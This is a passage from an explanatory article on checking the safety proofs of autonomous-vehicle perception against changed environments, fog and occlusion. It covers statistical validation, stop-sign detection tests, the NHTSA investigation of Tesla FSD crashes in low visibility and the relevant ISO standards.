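Error rates can also change without any single observation that breaks an assumption. A detector that misses 2% of obstacles in one city may miss 6% in another. Peper and colleagues calculate the probability that a new environment still fits an interval model, which gives a range for the probability of each perception error:

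1. They build the intervals from data in the original environment, E.
2. PRISM finds the lowest probability of a safe run that the intervals allow, 1 − β.
3. In the new environment, E′, they count the perception network's outputs in each state. Starting from the assumption that all error rates are equally likely, they use these counts to calculate a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each error rate now is.
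4. They calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true rates in E′ lie inside the intervals.

The result is a probability about a probability:

Pr[ Pr(a run in E′ is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability describes the luck of a single run, and the outer one describes what the engineers still don't know about the new environment. (The printed theorem has E in place of E′, evidently a slip.)

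Take the earlier example of a detector that missed nothing in 100 independent frames, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 3.6% for its miss rate. The engineers then test it in a new environment:

| Frames in the new environment | Misses | Probability that the miss rate is within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 0 | 33% |
| 100 | 0 | 98% |
| 100 | 1 | 88% |
| 100 | 3 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 16% |

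The probability is low when there is little data, so nobody can pass the check by skipping the tests. If PRISM's safety bound is 99% and there is one miss in 100 frames, the probability that at least 99% of runs are safe is 88%. The chance that the next run is safe is then at least 0.88 × 0.99, or 87%.

This example has only one state, but the guarantee requires the error rates in every state to lie within their intervals. If 20 independent states each have a 98% probability of meeting this requirement, the probability that they all do is only about 67%. Peper and colleagues instead report the median over all states, because states with little data would dominate a worst-case figure. The median is reasonable for detecting a change of environment, but it doesn't support the guarantee, because half of the states may score lower, including the ones where crashes happen.

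Their main test was a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. In four datasets from the original environment, the median probability was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large bias in the position estimates, the median was zero, and the agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. A cut-off of 50% would have detected all ten changes without a false alarm, but with only four unchanged datasets, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 60%. An inspector who required 95% would have rejected even the original environment. The test also left out smaller biases, the borderline cases where an inspector most needs help, because it was unclear whether those environments still fitted the model.

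For mountain car, Peper and colleagues report a safety bound of 99.91%. This bound applies to starts close to the goal, including one where the car is already moving at top speed and could reach the goal in four steps. They validated this model only on images with the same noise level as the original data, so the experiment does not show whether the method would detect a change in a camera's images.

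### Testing conditions that the proof left out

The checklist also helps engineers choose further tests. For example, the color braking proof by Akinwande and colleagues doesn't cover night, fog or partly hidden objects. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues tested all three conditions in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), but on a different task, recognizing a stop sign. They simulated a car approaching the sign at 48 km/h in 972 combinations of weather, sun position and obstruction, then in 1,056 more with harsher weather and altered signs.

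They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). To pass, five object detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. The following cases all failed:

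| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Where it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Rain by day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 19.55 m, then lost until about 8 m |

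Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun did the most harm. But in the four ambulance cases, bad weather added only one or two metres to the delay in recognition that the ambulance caused alone. A proof that covered fog and darkness but assumed a clear view of the sign would have missed the main problem.

The pass mark is too lenient in the rain, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. But it is strict when one of the five detectors misses the sign, because the other four must then average 0.94 to pass. The simulator sets fog as a percentage, which engineers would have to convert to visibility in metres before comparing the results with the severity range of a proof.

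### Monitoring conditions while driving

A vehicle also has to notice when conditions leave the range of the proof. For fog, it can estimate the severity from lane markings. By Koschmieder's law, the brightness difference D between white paint and dark road is proportional to exp(−βd) at distance d in fog of density β. Two markings at different distances therefore give

β = ln(D₁/D₂)/(d₂ − d₁)

If the difference is 0.40 at 10 metres and 0.22 at 30 metres, β is 0.030 per metre and visibility is about 100 metres. An error of 0.02 in the second measurement would put visibility between 86 and 117 metres, so the vehicle should assume 86. The estimate also requires both markings to be equally bright in clear weather, so worn paint could make the fog seem thicker or thinner than it is.

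The alarm has to go off before conditions reach the limit of what the proof covers. A car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in three seconds, so if the monitor takes that long to respond, the proof must also cover any change in the fog over that distance. If the proof holds down to 50 metres of visibility, engineers might set the alarm to go off when visibility falls to 100 metres.

This approach doesn't work for a type of noise that the model leaves out, because there is no severity to estimate. Disagreement between several detectors is one possible warning sign. Vassilev and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation of the detectors' confidence and found that it often rose when recognition was poor. But in one test with an altered stop sign in clear weather, average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres while the detectors largely agreed, so an alarm based on disagreement could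 have missed the failure. Peper and colleagues' method doesn't work during a drive because it requires the true state, but engineers could use it regularly to check recorded drives.

False alarms are less of a problem for a fog monitor than for a spoofing detector, because fog is much more common than attacks. Suppose fog is present for 2% of driving time, and a monitor detects 99% of foggy minutes but goes off in 1% of clear ones. In 1,000 minutes, it gives about 20 correct alarms and 10 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the vehicle responds by slowing down, but not if it makes an emergency stop.

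Slowing down is a sensible first response, but the car may have to slow down a lot. In the worst ambulance cases, the detectors recognized the sign at about 12 metres. By the formula above, a car on a wet road can stop within that distance only at 20 km/h or less. If the car cannot safely drive that slowly, it has to hand over to a driver or find a place to stop. The proof should cover this fallback, because it begins when the sensors are already unreliable.

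### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver to take over when it cannot cope. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead, and a degradation detection system is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

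NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

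A late warning is of little use. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver who takes two seconds to react needs about 109 metres to stop. The alert therefore has to come about four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, because one second before impact the car is only 28 metres away.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's latest official step was a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. As of December 5, 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

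Many of the questions in NHTSA's letter would be useful to any inspector. The agency asks which conditions the system cannot recognize, how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection and the alert. It also requests counts of correct and false alarms, and asks whether changes to reduce false braking had side effects. It asks, too, about a 2024 update that changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

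The nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because drives in which a warning worked rarely end in a crash. They don't give a crash rate for fog either, because NHTSA asked for Tesla's mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### Natural noise and attacks in the standards

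The car industry covers natural noise and attacks in separate standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs inadequately, for example when fog hides another car from the camera. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles.

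None of the three standards requires a formal proof. Manufacturers must analyze the risks and present evidence that they have dealt with them adequately, which can include a proof. Compliance therefore doesn't mean that anyone has proved the system safe, and an inspector cannot reject a system under these standards merely because it has no proof.

The split between standards is awkward for sensors because an ordinary cause and an attack can produce the same reading. When a mirror makes a car brake for a ghost object, ISO 21448 covers the case if a builder installed the mirror, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers it if an attacker did. Separate teams may make different assumptions about what the scanner can report, so it would be safer to keep one list of sensor effects, with the ordinary causes and possible attacks for each.

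The attack analysis also has to produce a firm limit that the proof can use, such as three adjacent rays. Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 rate how feasible an attack is, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it requires. A low rating does not rule the attack out, so the proof cannot rely on the rating. The limit needs a review date because spoofing attacks have quickly become more powerful.
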